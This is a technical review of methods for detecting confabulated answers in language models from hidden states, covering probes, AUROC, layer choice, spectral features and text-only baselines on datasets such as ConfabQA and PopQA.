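# Detecting confabulation in language models from hidden states, and whether the detectors transfer between models

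## Confabulation, hidden states and how detectors are scored

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it usually produces a well-formed answer whether or not its training supplied the fact, and its wrong answers often read exactly like right ones. One can try to catch these errors by looking the answer up, or by asking the same question several times and comparing the replies. Hidden-state detectors instead estimate whether an answer is fluent but wrong from the numbers that the model computes while it reads the question or writes the answer. A system with a reliable detector could warn its user, withhold the answer or run a search first. Each model computes its own numbers, so a detector built for one model cannot simply be run on another, and how well it transfers is a separate question from how well it works on the original model.

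### Four kinds of reply

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, a question like "Who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony?" (the answer is Rod Steiger). The model confidently named the wrong actor.

Replies to the question of who won fall into four classes. A correct answer names Steiger and does not hedge. A model that cannot produce his name can still give any of the other three. A refusal offers no answer, as in "I don't know who won." (The term here does not cover declining a dangerous request.) A hedged answer offers content but states its own uncertainty, as in "I'm not sure, but it may have been Paul Newman." It counts as hedged even when the guess is right. A confabulated answer, such as "Paul Newman won," is a fluent wrong answer, asserted without any sign of doubt, to a question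 whose answer the model does not produce correctly.

Published datasets do not always separate the four. Kazei uses three labels, "correct", "refusal" and "wrong", so a hedged guess has to go under one of them. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) groups refusals with hedged answers as "expressed uncertainty". Two detectors with the same score, one on each set of labels, would therefore have separated different kinds of answers.

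Kim and colleagues want to distinguish confident errors from admitted doubt because a confident error gives the reader no cue to check it. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish confident errors from admitted doubt, and four said their own work had done so.

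Accuracy figures also hide the difference. *The Character of Confabulation* describes a test of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on trivia questions, with step-by-step reasoning on and off. With reasoning off, the model refused 69% of the time and got 3% right. With reasoning on, it attempted every question, got 17% right and confabulated on 66%. The test covered only 200 answers from one very small model, but a change that large is unlikely to be chance. It means that a class label describes how a model behaves in a particular setting, not the question itself.

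A confabulated answer is also weaker evidence of ignorance than it looks. Kim and colleagues took the questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered incorrectly and asked them again with different wording or settings, without adding information. The models answered 62% of them correctly at least once. The definition above therefore describes only the model's output and leaves open whether the model has stored the fact.

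### The word and its senses

"Hallucination" is the more common term, but some authors want to replace it. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a language model perceives nothing, so it cannot misperceive and is instead making things up. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for producing false details without recognising them as false, which clinicians see in dementia and after some brain injuries. They concede that fewer people understand this term. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* limits the comparison between patients and models to observable behaviour, since both fill gaps with something coherent, and finds no shared mechanism. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a companion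 to its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, lists confabulation among the risks of generative AI and defines it as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content".

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) narrows this broad sense of confabulation to answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. In the paper's example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D, under identical instructions. The definition excludes errors that a model repeats consistently because it learned them from bad data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. A model that has learned a popular misconception and repeats it every time is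 therefore confabulating only in the broad sense. The narrow sense is still used, for instance in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*.

Kim and colleagues have since used "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense to Farquhar's, although Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers. They apply it only to confident errors that persist through every rewording and decoding setting they try. The sotorasib error would not qualify, because the model answers correctly in some samples.

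From here on, this report uses "confabulation" in the broad sense. Applying it takes only one answer and a reference to check it against, whereas the narrow sense requires repeated samples of the same question (Farquhar and colleagues drew ten for their measure). The broad sense still allows some comparison with their results, because they scored their method on whether it predicted that an answer was incorrect, and they counted consistent errors as incorrect.

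### Hidden states and probes

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3-1.7B has about 152,000 of them. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises a token's vector using the tokens before it. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. In Qwen3-1.7B, each hidden state has 2,048 numbers, and each token has 29 hidden states, one on entering the stack and one after each of the 28 layers. The model uses the last layer's hidden state at the last token to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one as the next token. The written answer contains only the tokens picked, which is one reason to examine the hidden states.

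A language model answers in two phases. It first processes the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill. It then generates the answer one token at a time. The software appends the chosen token to the text, the model processes that token, and this repeats until the answer ends. A token's state can draw only on that token and those before it, so the last token of the prompt is the first whose state can reflect the whole question. Kazei reads the 29 states at that token, before the model generates any of the answer.

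A detector of this kind predicts whether an answer will be right before the model generates it. A detector that reads states during or after generation has more information, but those states also reflect the wording of the answer, and a classifier may pick up on wording that anyone could see in the text. When the software samples tokens at random, the same prompt can lead to a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next, as with sotorasib, even though the states at the end of the prompt are identical. A detector that reads only those states can therefore give only the probability of a right answer. Kazei avoids this problem with greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable token, so the prompt determines the answer.

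A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states while the model stays fixed. The researcher has the model answer a few hundred or a few thousand questions, labels each answer, stores the hidden states and fits a classifier that turns a state into a score. The classifier is often a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. If it does well on questions not used in the fitting, the states contain information that separates the classes. This doesn't show that the model uses that information, or that the information concerns the model's knowledge. The state at the end of a question also encodes the question, including its topic and any year it mentions, and the probe may rely on those. Careful researchers therefore also fit surface baselines, which are classifiers that don't use the hidden states.

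Researchers developed this approach in 2022 and 2023. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models at Anthropic to predict, from the question alone, how likely they were to answer it correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question to measure how often the model was right, and read the prediction at the question's last token. Because they retrained the entire model, their method was not a probe in the sense used here. They also warned that the model might be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether it knew the answer itself. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) did not retrain the models they studied, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B. They fed each model 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, trained a small neural network on the hidden states from five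 topics, and tested whether it could tell true statements from false ones on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% on OPT and 83% on Llama 2, compared with about 50% for guessing. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy because they come from the best of the five layers tried, chosen by its results on the test topics.

Nearly all of these statements came from tables of facts or from ChatGPT, and the models under study only read them. Detecting false statements is related to detecting confabulation, but it isn't the same task. According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann showed that the classifier, trained on affirmative statements, fails on negated ones. It is still used as a standard of comparison, and in *PARALLAX* (2026) it had the highest score of the internal-state detectors compared on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

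### AUROC and what it leaves out

That score was an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.751. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. At 0.751, the detector ranks about three in four such pairs correctly.

Suppose a detector gives three confabulated answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three hedged answers the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Each confabulated answer can be paired with each hedged one, which makes nine pairs. The 0.9 beats all three hedged scores, and so does the 0.7. The 0.4 beats 0.3 and 0.2 but loses to 0.6. Eight pairs of the nine are in order, and the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. (A tie would count as half a pair.)

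AUROC depends on which answers the confabulated ones are compared with. If three correct answers with scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 replace the hedged ones, the 0.9 wins three pairs, the 0.7 wins two and the 0.4 wins none, for an AUROC of 5/9, or 0.56. The result has gone from good to barely better than guessing, although the detector and its scores for the confabulated answers are the same. Kazei reports an AUROC of 0.944 on Qwen3-1.7B for wrong answers against refusals, and it would be a mistake to expect a similar figure for wrong answers against correct ones.

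AUROC also doesn't depend on the size of the scores, only on their order. Halving all six scores in the first example leaves the AUROC at 0.89, but a rule that flags everything above 0.5 now flags nothing. Azaria and Mitchell ran into this problem when they tested their classifier on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written. With hidden states from the 28th layer, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.76, but with the usual cut-off of 0.5 it classified only 64% of the sentences correctly, because it rated most of them as true. Moving the cut-off to 0.88, a value they found on a held-out 30% of the sentences, raised accuracy on the rest to 71%.

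Kadavath and colleagues found the same problem. When their largest model was trained to predict its own success on trivia only, it ranked arithmetic questions very well but gave poor probabilities for them. Its AUROC was 0.928, but its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.194. A constant prediction of 50% would score 0.25, and the same model scored 0.042 when its training included arithmetic.

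The omission that matters most to a user is how common confabulation is. Take a detector that catches 80% of confabulated answers and wrongly flags 10% of all others, and let it run on 1,000 answers of which 5%, or 50, are confabulated. It catches 40 of the 50. It also flags 95 of the 950 other answers. Of its 135 alarms 40 are right, which is about 30%. In general, if a share p of answers is confabulated, the share of alarms that are right is

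0.8p / (0.8p + 0.1(1 − p)).

At p = 1% this comes to about 7%. The AUROC doesn't reflect this drop, because it compares one positive with one negative and doesn't depend on how many there are of each. If the detector output only yes or no, its AUROC would be 0.85 at any p.

Test sets make the problem easy to overlook because they are usually built to include plenty of errors to study. Qwen3-1.7B answered 402 of Kazei's 784 questions wrong, or 51%. At that error rate, with the same rates of hits and false alarms, the detector would be right in about 89% of its alarms. If only 5% of answers were confabulated, the detector would have to cut its false alarms from 10% of the other answers to about 4%, while still catching 80% of the confabulated ones, for even half its alarms to be right.

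## How hidden states are turned into a detection score

Suppose Qwen3-1.7B answers the Best Actor question with "Paul Newman won.", which is four tokens long. The hidden states of those tokens hold 237,568 numbers, which a detector has to reduce to one score. Its designer chooses which tokens and layers to read and what to compute from their hidden states, then fits a classifier to labelled answers and runs it on new ones. Published detectors differ at each of these steps.

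### Token position

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict from a hidden state how much a model's answers to a question would vary in meaning. They compared hidden states at the last token of the prompt and the last token of the answer, using four models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Phi-3 families. On short answers, AUROC at the end of the answer was between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the question set. It was only slightly lower at the end of the prompt, so the hidden state already contains much of the information before the model starts to write.

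The last token of an answer may be only a full stop, as in "Paul Newman won." A detector could instead read the tokens that make the claim, if they could be identified. Readings can vary widely between tokens of the same answer. In an example from *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a model was asked what area a business district exceeds and answered "18.5 hectares", where the reference answer was 100. When run on one token at a time, the paper's detector gave "hectares" a 4% chance of being right and the digit 8 a 99% chance. The paper concludes that single-token readings work for the key tokens of an answer but are unreliable for the rest.

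Averaging the readings from every token in the answer avoids having to choose one token, but whether it helps depends on how many tokens carry the signal. Suppose confabulation shifts a token's reading by s, and each reading also varies randomly and independently with standard deviation σ. Averaging T tokens reduces the random variation to σ/√T. If every token is shifted, the average shift is still s, so the signal-to-noise ratio rises by a factor of √T. If only one token is shifted, the average shift is s/T, so the ratio is lower by a factor of √T than if that token were read alone. In a 100-token answer with a single wrong name, averaging would leave a tenth of the original ratio. This is only a rough guide, because neighbouring tokens are not independent, but it suggests that averaging suits short answers better than long ones with one error.

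### Layer

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, fitted a probe to every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fed each model factual and false answers from three datasets, including TruthfulQA, rather than answers the models had written, and read the state at the last token. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, AUROC was 0.918 at the last layer, 0.941 at the middle layer and 0.952 at the best layer for each combination. The best layer was between the 12th and the 14th in Llama, between the 14th and the 16th in Mistral, and the 18th in Qwen.

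Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) also used supplied answers in *The Confidence Manifold*, testing 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters on TruthfulQA. The last layer was best in the three GPT-2 models, which were the smallest. In the others, the best layer was 46% to 75% of the way through the stack. When they reduced Mistral-7B's states to five dimensions, AUROC ranged from 0.52 at the first layer to about 0.9 at the 23rd.

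Kossen and colleagues suggest that late layers can do worse because they mostly prepare the next token, which at the end of a long answer has little to do with whether the answer is right. In their results on short answers, however, AUROC rose towards the later layers, so no fixed rule about which layer to use covers every case.

Picking the layer by its test results inflates the score, as it did for Azaria and Mitchell. Lee and colleagues avoid this with their LayerMix method. They rank the layers by cross-validation on the training answers, repeatedly fitting a probe to four fifths of the answers and testing it on the rest. They then fit a probe to each of the top five layers and average the probes' outputs. LayerMix scored 0.954, about the same as the best single layer, without using the test answers to choose layers.

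A more elaborate option is to train a network to weigh the layers. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) compresses each layer's state and passes the layers in order through a small transformer, the type of network that language models use. When Lee and colleagues trained this probe on their stored states, it scored 0.928 on supplied answers, no better than a plain average.

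### Linear probes and class means

The classifier at the chosen layer is most often a linear probe,

score = sigmoid(w·h + b).

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the weighted sum of the numbers in the state. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that confabulated answers in the training set score close to 1 and the comparison class scores close to 0.

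A hidden state has thousands of numbers and a training set may have only hundreds of answers, so many choices of w fit the training answers by chance. The usual remedy, L2 regularisation, penalises large weights. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a strong penalty raised average AUROC from 0.928 to 0.952. A small neural network, which can learn curved boundaries, then did no better than the linear probe, and the two differed by at most 0.002 in any of the nine combinations.

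A simpler way to get w is to take the difference of two averages:

w = mean of the confabulated states − mean of the comparison states.

In a model whose hidden states have only two numbers each, three confabulated answers might have a mean state of (4, 5) and three correct answers a mean of (4, 3). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives w = (0, 2).

| Class | State h | w·h with w = (0, 2) | w·h with w = (−1, 1) |
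|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulated | (2, 3) | 6 | 1 |
| Confabulated | (4, 5) | 10 | 1 |
| Confabulated | (6, 7) | 14 | 1 |
| Correct | (2, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| Correct | (4, 3) | 6 | −1 |
| Correct | (6, 5) | 10 | −1 |

With b set to −8, the point halfway between the two means scores 0.5. The confabulated answer at (4, 5) scores sigmoid(10 − 8) = 0.88, but so does the correct answer at (6, 5). Over all nine pairs of one confabulated and one correct answer, with ties counting half, the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78.

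In both classes, answers with a large first number also have a large second number, so the classes scatter along the same diagonal. In a real model, such scatter might come from the topic of the question. The difference of means does not account for the scatter, but a fitted probe can find the weights (−1, 1), which cancel it and separate the classes perfectly.

Real hidden states behave similarly. Lee and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.834 from the difference of means alone and 0.952 from the fitted probe. Shrinkage linear discriminant analysis, which uses the same two means but also corrects for an estimate of the classes' shared scatter, reached 0.920. That closes about 73% of the gap, so most of the fitted probe's advantage comes from correcting for scatter.

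Cho and colleagues argue that two means are enough if one first reduces the state to a few well-chosen dimensions. They use partial least squares, which looks for the directions in which the states vary most closely with the correctness label. In the reduced space they classify an answer by its distances to the two class centres. Written as a score for confabulation, with d₁ the distance to the confabulated centre and d₂ the distance to the correct one, their rule is

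score = e^(−d₁) / (e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂)).

In the example above, (4, 5) lies at distance 0 from the confabulated centre and 2 from the correct one, which again gives a score of 0.88. Across nine models, this rule came within 0.02 AUROC of a linear probe.

That comparison used a probe in the same reduced space. On GPT-2, the two methods scored 0.771 and 0.773 in eight dimensions, while a probe on the full state scored 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.04 across test splits. Full-state probes scored from 0.80 on GPT-2 to 0.97 on Llama-3.2-3B, and the difference of means without dimensionality reduction scored from 0.72 to 0.91. In both studies, therefore, the means carried most of the signal, and a probe fitted to the full state extracted somewhat more.

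Cho and colleagues and Lee and colleagues seem to disagree about how many dimensions are useful. In every model that Cho and colleagues tested, AUROC peaked at between 2 and 8 dimensions and then fell. On GPT-2 it fell from 0.76 at 3 dimensions to 0.62 at 32. Lee and colleagues got only 0.910 from two dimensions and got their best single-layer results from the full state. The number of labels probably explains part of this difference. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a three-dimensional reduction beat the full state with up to 200 labelled answers, and the full state won with 500 or more. They also used a much stronger penalty on large weights, which makes extra dimensions less harmful. The range of 2 to 8 therefore describes how many dimensions a classifier can use with a given method and number of labels, not how many the model uses to represent correctness. The practical advantage of class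 centres is that they need few labels. On GPT-2, 25 labelled answers gave 0.69, about 90% of what the full training set gave.

### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen and colleagues trained a probe to predict not correctness but semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues use to find arbitrary answers. For each training question, they had the model write one answer with greedy decoding and stored a hidden state. They then sampled ten more answers at random, and a second language model grouped those that implied each other. Semantic entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over the groups, where p is each group's share of the answers. With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is 1 bit if five samples name the protein variant G12C and five name G12D, and 0 if all ten name the same variant.

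A linear probe was trained to predict from the stored hidden state whether a question had high or low semantic entropy. The cutoff was chosen to minimize the variation within the two groups. Once trained, the probe needs only one pass through the model, whereas measuring semantic entropy directly requires generating about ten extra answers. Training doesn't require reference answers, because the labels come from the model's own samples.

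To check that the probe responds to the model's uncertainty, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too, although it had been trained without such passages. On a set of biomedical questions, however, even the early layers of Llama 2 7B gave very high AUROCs, probably because the set includes many yes-or-no questions. Answers to these have few possible meanings, so a probe could do well just by recognising the form of the question.

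Semantic entropy probes predicted errors about as well as probes trained on correctness when the test questions came from the same sets as the training questions. Average differences in AUROC ranged from 0.020 in favour of the correctness probes to 0.028 in favour of the semantic entropy probes. On question sets left out of the training, the semantic entropy probes did better by 0.022 to 0.105. They still did worse than the methods that draw ten samples.

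If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is 0, so even a perfect semantic entropy probe would classify that answer as safe. TruthfulQA contains many questions that models consistently get wrong in this way. On that benchmark, Cho and colleagues measured semantic entropy directly on four models and got AUROCs of only 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 for probes trained on correctness. Semantic entropy probes are therefore better suited to detecting confabulation in Farquhar's narrow sense than in the broad sense used here.

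### Changes between layers

All of these probes use the state at some layer, whereas the ICR Probe of Zhang and colleagues uses the change in state from one layer to the next. In each layer, attention adds information from other tokens to a token's state, and then a feed-forward network adds information stored in the model's weights. The ICR score (for "information contribution to residual stream") estimates which of these two steps accounts for more of the change.

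For token i at layer ℓ, the change is Δ = x_i^ℓ − x_i^(ℓ−1), where x stands for a hidden state. The calculation compares two sets of shares over the tokens in the context:

1. For each token j, it measures how far Δ points towards that token's state, Δ·x_j / ‖x_j‖, where ‖x_j‖ is the length of x_j. It turns these numbers into shares P that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total.
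2. It takes the attention that token i pays to each token j, averaged over the layer's parallel attention units, as a second set of shares Q.
3. It measures how far P and Q differ by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q and KL(P‖M) = Σ P log(P/M).

If there are two context tokens, with P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.9, 0.1), the average M is (0.7, 0.3) and the score is 0.15, using base-2 logarithms. If P and Q are identical, the score is 0. A low score means that the state moved towards the tokens the model was attending to. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that attention drove the change, and a high score as a sign that the feed-forward network did. This is an interpretation, because the score only measures the mismatch between P and Q.

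The ICR Probe averages the scores over the tokens, which leaves one number per layer, or 42 for Gemma-2-9B. A neural network with fewer than 16,000 parameters turns these numbers into the probability that the answer is right. On three models' answers to questions from four datasets, AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.84. The ICR Probe beat all five comparison methods in ten of the twelve model-dataset combinations. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier did better in the other two, both on trivia. Replacing the attention shares with equal shares on Gemma-2 lowered AUROC from 0.80–0.84 to 0.77–0.80, so most of the useful information comes from the direction of the change.

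Lee and colleagues got only 0.578 with the same method on supplied answers. They don't dispute the original figures, and they caution that the method's designers meant it for answers that a model generates itself. Scores from different set-ups are a poor basis for ranking detectors, because a method that does well on generated answers can fail on supplied ones, or the reverse.

### Spectral features

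Spectral features describe the shape of a set of states and ignore where the set lies. Stack the states of an answer's tokens at one layer into a matrix, one row per token. The singular values of this matrix measure how far the rows extend along a series of perpendicular directions, from the greatest extent to the least. If p is each value's share of their sum, then

spectral entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

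effective rank = 2^(spectral entropy).

Singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1 have shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their spectral entropy is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits, and their effective rank is 2^1.75, or about 3.4. Four equal values give 2 bits and an effective rank of 4. Effective rank thus counts the directions that the states occupy, giving less weight to weak ones. Definitions vary, and squaring the singular values before taking shares would lower the first example to 1.19 bits and an effective rank of 2.3.

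These features are attractive because they allow comparisons between models. A linear probe for Qwen3-1.7B has 2,048 weights and cannot be multiplied with a state from Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584 numbers. Equal widths would not solve the problem, because training gives each model its own coordinates, and the 17th number in one model's states need not correspond to the 17th in another's. Spectral entropy is a single number at any width, and it stays the same if one rotates all the states together or multiplies them all by a constant. The number of tokens does affect it, since a matrix with ten rows has at most ten singular values above zero, so longer answers can reach higher ranks. And although the units are comparable, a given value need not indicate confabulation in both models. (The ICR score is also independent of width, but a model with more layers produces a longer list of scores.)

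There is little evidence so far that features of this kind detect errors well. Cho and colleagues tested one from the detector LLM-Check, the average logarithm of the singular values of a matrix that records how similar an answer's tokens are to one another. Unlike spectral entropy, this average changes when all the states get larger. On GPT-2-Large it reached 0.53 at the best of eight layers, close to guessing, while distance to the class centres reached 0.79 on the same data. Zhang and colleagues got between 0.52 and 0.58 from LLM-Check on generated answers, but they describe it as using attention matrices, so they may have run a different version. LLM-Check uses no training labels, and a classifier trained on spectral entropy or effective rank could do better.

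### A direction or a spread

The difference-of-means method works only if confabulated states have a different average from the others. They might instead have the same average but a wider spread. Suppose a measurement gives −1 and 1 for two correct answers and −3 and 3 for two confabulated ones. Both pairs average 0, and ranking the answers by the measurement gives an AUROC of 0.5. Ranking them by its absolute value gives an AUROC of 1.

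In the blog post *Confident confabulation is a variance signal, not a direction*, the developer Hendricks argues that confident confabulation shows up in the spread of a model's internal measurements. He ran about 124 prompts through one model, ranging from ordinary factual questions to questions built on invented premises, and compared correct answers with answers that confidently accepted a false premise. As the model wrote, he tracked the change in the uncertainty of its next-token probabilities and the change in its internal representation from step to step. Neither differed on average between the two groups, but the size of the representation change had about seven times as much variance for confabulated answers. A weighted combination that relied mainly on the sizes of the changes reached an AUROC of about 0.72.

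The main limitation is that neither quantity could have revealed a direction in the hidden states, because each measures only how far the representation moved at a step, not which way. Hendricks did not fit a probe to the states themselves, so his finding of no average difference applies only to his two measurements. The wider spread could also come from stranger prompts, since correct answers came largely from ordinary questions and confabulated ones from questions with invented premises. He found no difference between the groups before generation began, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but a strange premise could still affect the steps that follow. He also states that the result needs to be repeated on a second model.

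The evidence for a direction comes from much more data. Lee and colleagues used about 30,000 labelled answers, and average AUROC fell from 0.928 to 0.499 when they removed the difference-of-means direction from the states. But this drop does not show that the signal has only one dimension. In the two-number example, removing that direction deletes the second number and leaves 2, 4 and 6 in both classes, for an AUROC of 0.5, even though the best detector used both numbers. Once the two class means coincide, any weighted sum of the remaining numbers has the same average in both classes, so a linear probe can barely separate the classes. Cho and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.51 after a similar removal in five models, and they point out that this test cannot distinguish a signal with one dimension from a signal with eight.

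They estimate the number of dimensions with another experiment, distributed alignment search, which looks for a small part of the state that flips the predicted label when swapped between a correct and an incorrect answer. The search worked best with one to five dimensions in the same five models. They also added the probe's direction to the states of Qwen2-7B while it was answering TruthfulQA questions. The error rate moved from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other, while a random direction changed it by less than one point, so the probe's direction has some influence on what the model writes.

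Lee and colleagues report that the variances along the 20 main directions are nearly identical in the two classes, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. These correlations don't rule out a difference in spread, because they would be just as high if every variance in one class were seven times as large. Their neural network is better evidence against such a difference, since it could have learned a boundary around a compact class but did no better than the linear probe. Cho and colleagues also tried classifiers that can use differences in spread, and none improved on the linear probe by more than 0.02.

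Both groups, however, used supplied answers and a single token, whereas Hendricks measured movement while the model wrote. A small pilot by Lee and colleagues suggests that using supplied answers matters. They applied the direction they had found with supplied answers in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to 817 answers that the model had generated. AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing, and the difference-of-means direction for the generated answers was almost perpendicular to the original one. The pilot does not rule out a separate direction for generated answers, and the linear correctness probes that Kossen and colleagues fitted to such answers depended on one.

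Current evidence favors the account based on a direction, by a wide margin for supplied answers but less securely for generated ones. A wider spread may still add information while the model is writing. Testing this would require computing both kinds of feature on the same generated answers and evaluating them on questions not used for fitting.

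## Controls for the question and the dataset

Hidden states also encode the question, so a probe can score well by recognising hard questions or artefacts of how the dataset was built. Testing the probe on new questions does not rule this out, because they usually come from the same source as the training questions, and the same features predict the model's errors in both sets.

Kazei's results for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, show how large this effect can be. His dataset, ConfabQA, has 784 factual questions, divided by a cutoff date that roughly marks the end of the models' training data. The model correctly answered 239 of the 296 questions about matters before the cutoff and 1 of the 488 about later matters. A probe predicted with 94.3% accuracy whether the model would answer correctly, compared with 69.4% for predicting failure every time. But without any access to the model,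 a rule that predicts success for every question about the earlier period and failure for all others is right for 239 + 487 = 726 questions, or 92.6%.

### Baselines that see only the question

A question-text baseline measures how much of a probe's accuracy such cues could account for. The procedure is:

1. Label the model's answers, for instance as correct or not correct.
2. Fit and test the probe by cross-validation, with the questions divided into five parts.
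3. Using the same divisions and the same labels, fit classifiers that receive only the questions.
4. Subtract the accuracy of the best of these classifiers from the accuracy of the probe. The result is the margin over the baseline.

The detector and the controls have to use the same splits of the data. Some parts of the data are easier than others, so a lucky split would otherwise affect the difference between their scores.

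Kazei fits four baselines. The first uses the words and word pairs in the question, with more weight on those that are rare in the dataset (TF-IDF). The second uses simple measurements, such as the question's length, any year it mentions, and its number of capitalised words, digits and commas. The third adds the domain (science, history, culture or cinema). The fourth also adds the category (well-known, obscure or post-cutoff), which reflects a person's judgement of how hard the question should be.

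The subtraction slightly favours the probe, because Kazei fits one to each of 29 layers and reports the best. Every measured accuracy contains some random error, and the highest of many is likely to be one that the error raised. If all layers were equally good, with independent errors of about 2 points each, the best of 29 would on average come out about 4 points too high. The best of four baselines would be about 2 points too high, so selection alone would give the probe a lead of about 2 points. Neighbouring layers hold similar states, so the real effect is smaller. Kazei measured it by shuffling the labels, which destroys any true relation between states and answers, and then searching for the best layer again. The probe still beat the word baseline by 0.6 points on average, and by more than 1.3 points in 5% of the shuffles. A margin of about one point is therefore no evidence that the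 hidden states contribute anything.

Another weakness of the procedure is that near-duplicate questions can end up in both the training and test parts, because ConfabQA's questions come from 21 files of templates, such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in {year}?" Kazei argues that this overlap helps the baselines at least as much as the probe, but he did not run a version that keeps all questions from a template on the same side of the split.

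### What the baselines leave of correctness probes

For Qwen3-1.7B, the baselines account for most of the probe's apparent success at predicting correct answers:

| ConfabQA questions | Most common label | Best text baseline | Best probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| 296 from before the cutoff | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| 153 obscure ones | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |

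The probe beats always guessing the most common label by 12.4 points on all questions and by 32.1 on those from before the cutoff. It beats the best text baseline by 2.4 and 3.0 points on the same two sets. On the obscure questions, a classifier that used only measurements such as length and year beat the best of the 29 probes by 2.5 points. That set is small, and the probe's accuracy varied by about 6 points between test parts, so the probe had no detectable advantage there, but the result doesn't show that it was worse.

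To check these margins, Kazei drew 30 random subsets in which half the answers were correct. The average margin on all questions was +4.3 points, with a range from +1.7 to +7.5, so the hidden states probably make a small real contribution. For each of the two smaller groups, the average was about +1, with a range that included zero. The labels came from Qwen3-1.7B grading its own answers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded them with web search, the probe's margin over the word baseline on all questions rose from 6.0 to 9.8 points, so noisy labels may have hidden part of the signal.

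Kazei then repeated the balanced test on samples from two other datasets: PopQA, which contains questions made from facts in the Wikidata database, and TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions.

| Model | Questions | Average margin | Range over 30 subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | PopQA | +4.4 | 2.1 to 6.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | PopQA | +5.8 | 2.3 to 11.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | PopQA | +24.9 | 20.6 to 29.0 |
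| Qwen3-1.7B | TriviaQA | +9.6 | 5.1 to 13.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | +21.3 | 19.5 to 22.9 |

Llama's hidden states contain information that the text classifiers did not find, and most of this signal separates correct answers from wrong ones. The probe could have been predicting refusals instead, because Llama refused 63% of the PopQA questions and the label "not correct" covers refusals as well as wrong answers. But when Kazei removed the refusals, margins of 20.8 and 17.7 points remained.

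He concludes that Llama's states hold far more information about correctness than Qwen's, and suggests that this is because Meta trained Llama against confident errors. His accuracy figures only partly support the comparison. Without refusals, the PopQA probes reached 82.4% on Llama and 79.2% on Qwen3-1.7B, while the best baselines reached 61.6% and 75.9%. The probe's margin over the baseline is therefore about 17 points larger for Llama, but about 14 of those points come from the difference between the baselines. The wording of a PopQA question predicts Qwen's successes much better than Llama's. (Llama's text classifiers also had fewer answers to learn from, but so did those for Qwen3-4B, whose margin stayed small.) On TriviaQA the probes account for more of the gap, since Llama's probe was 4.8 points better than Qwen's and its baseline 3.5 points worse.

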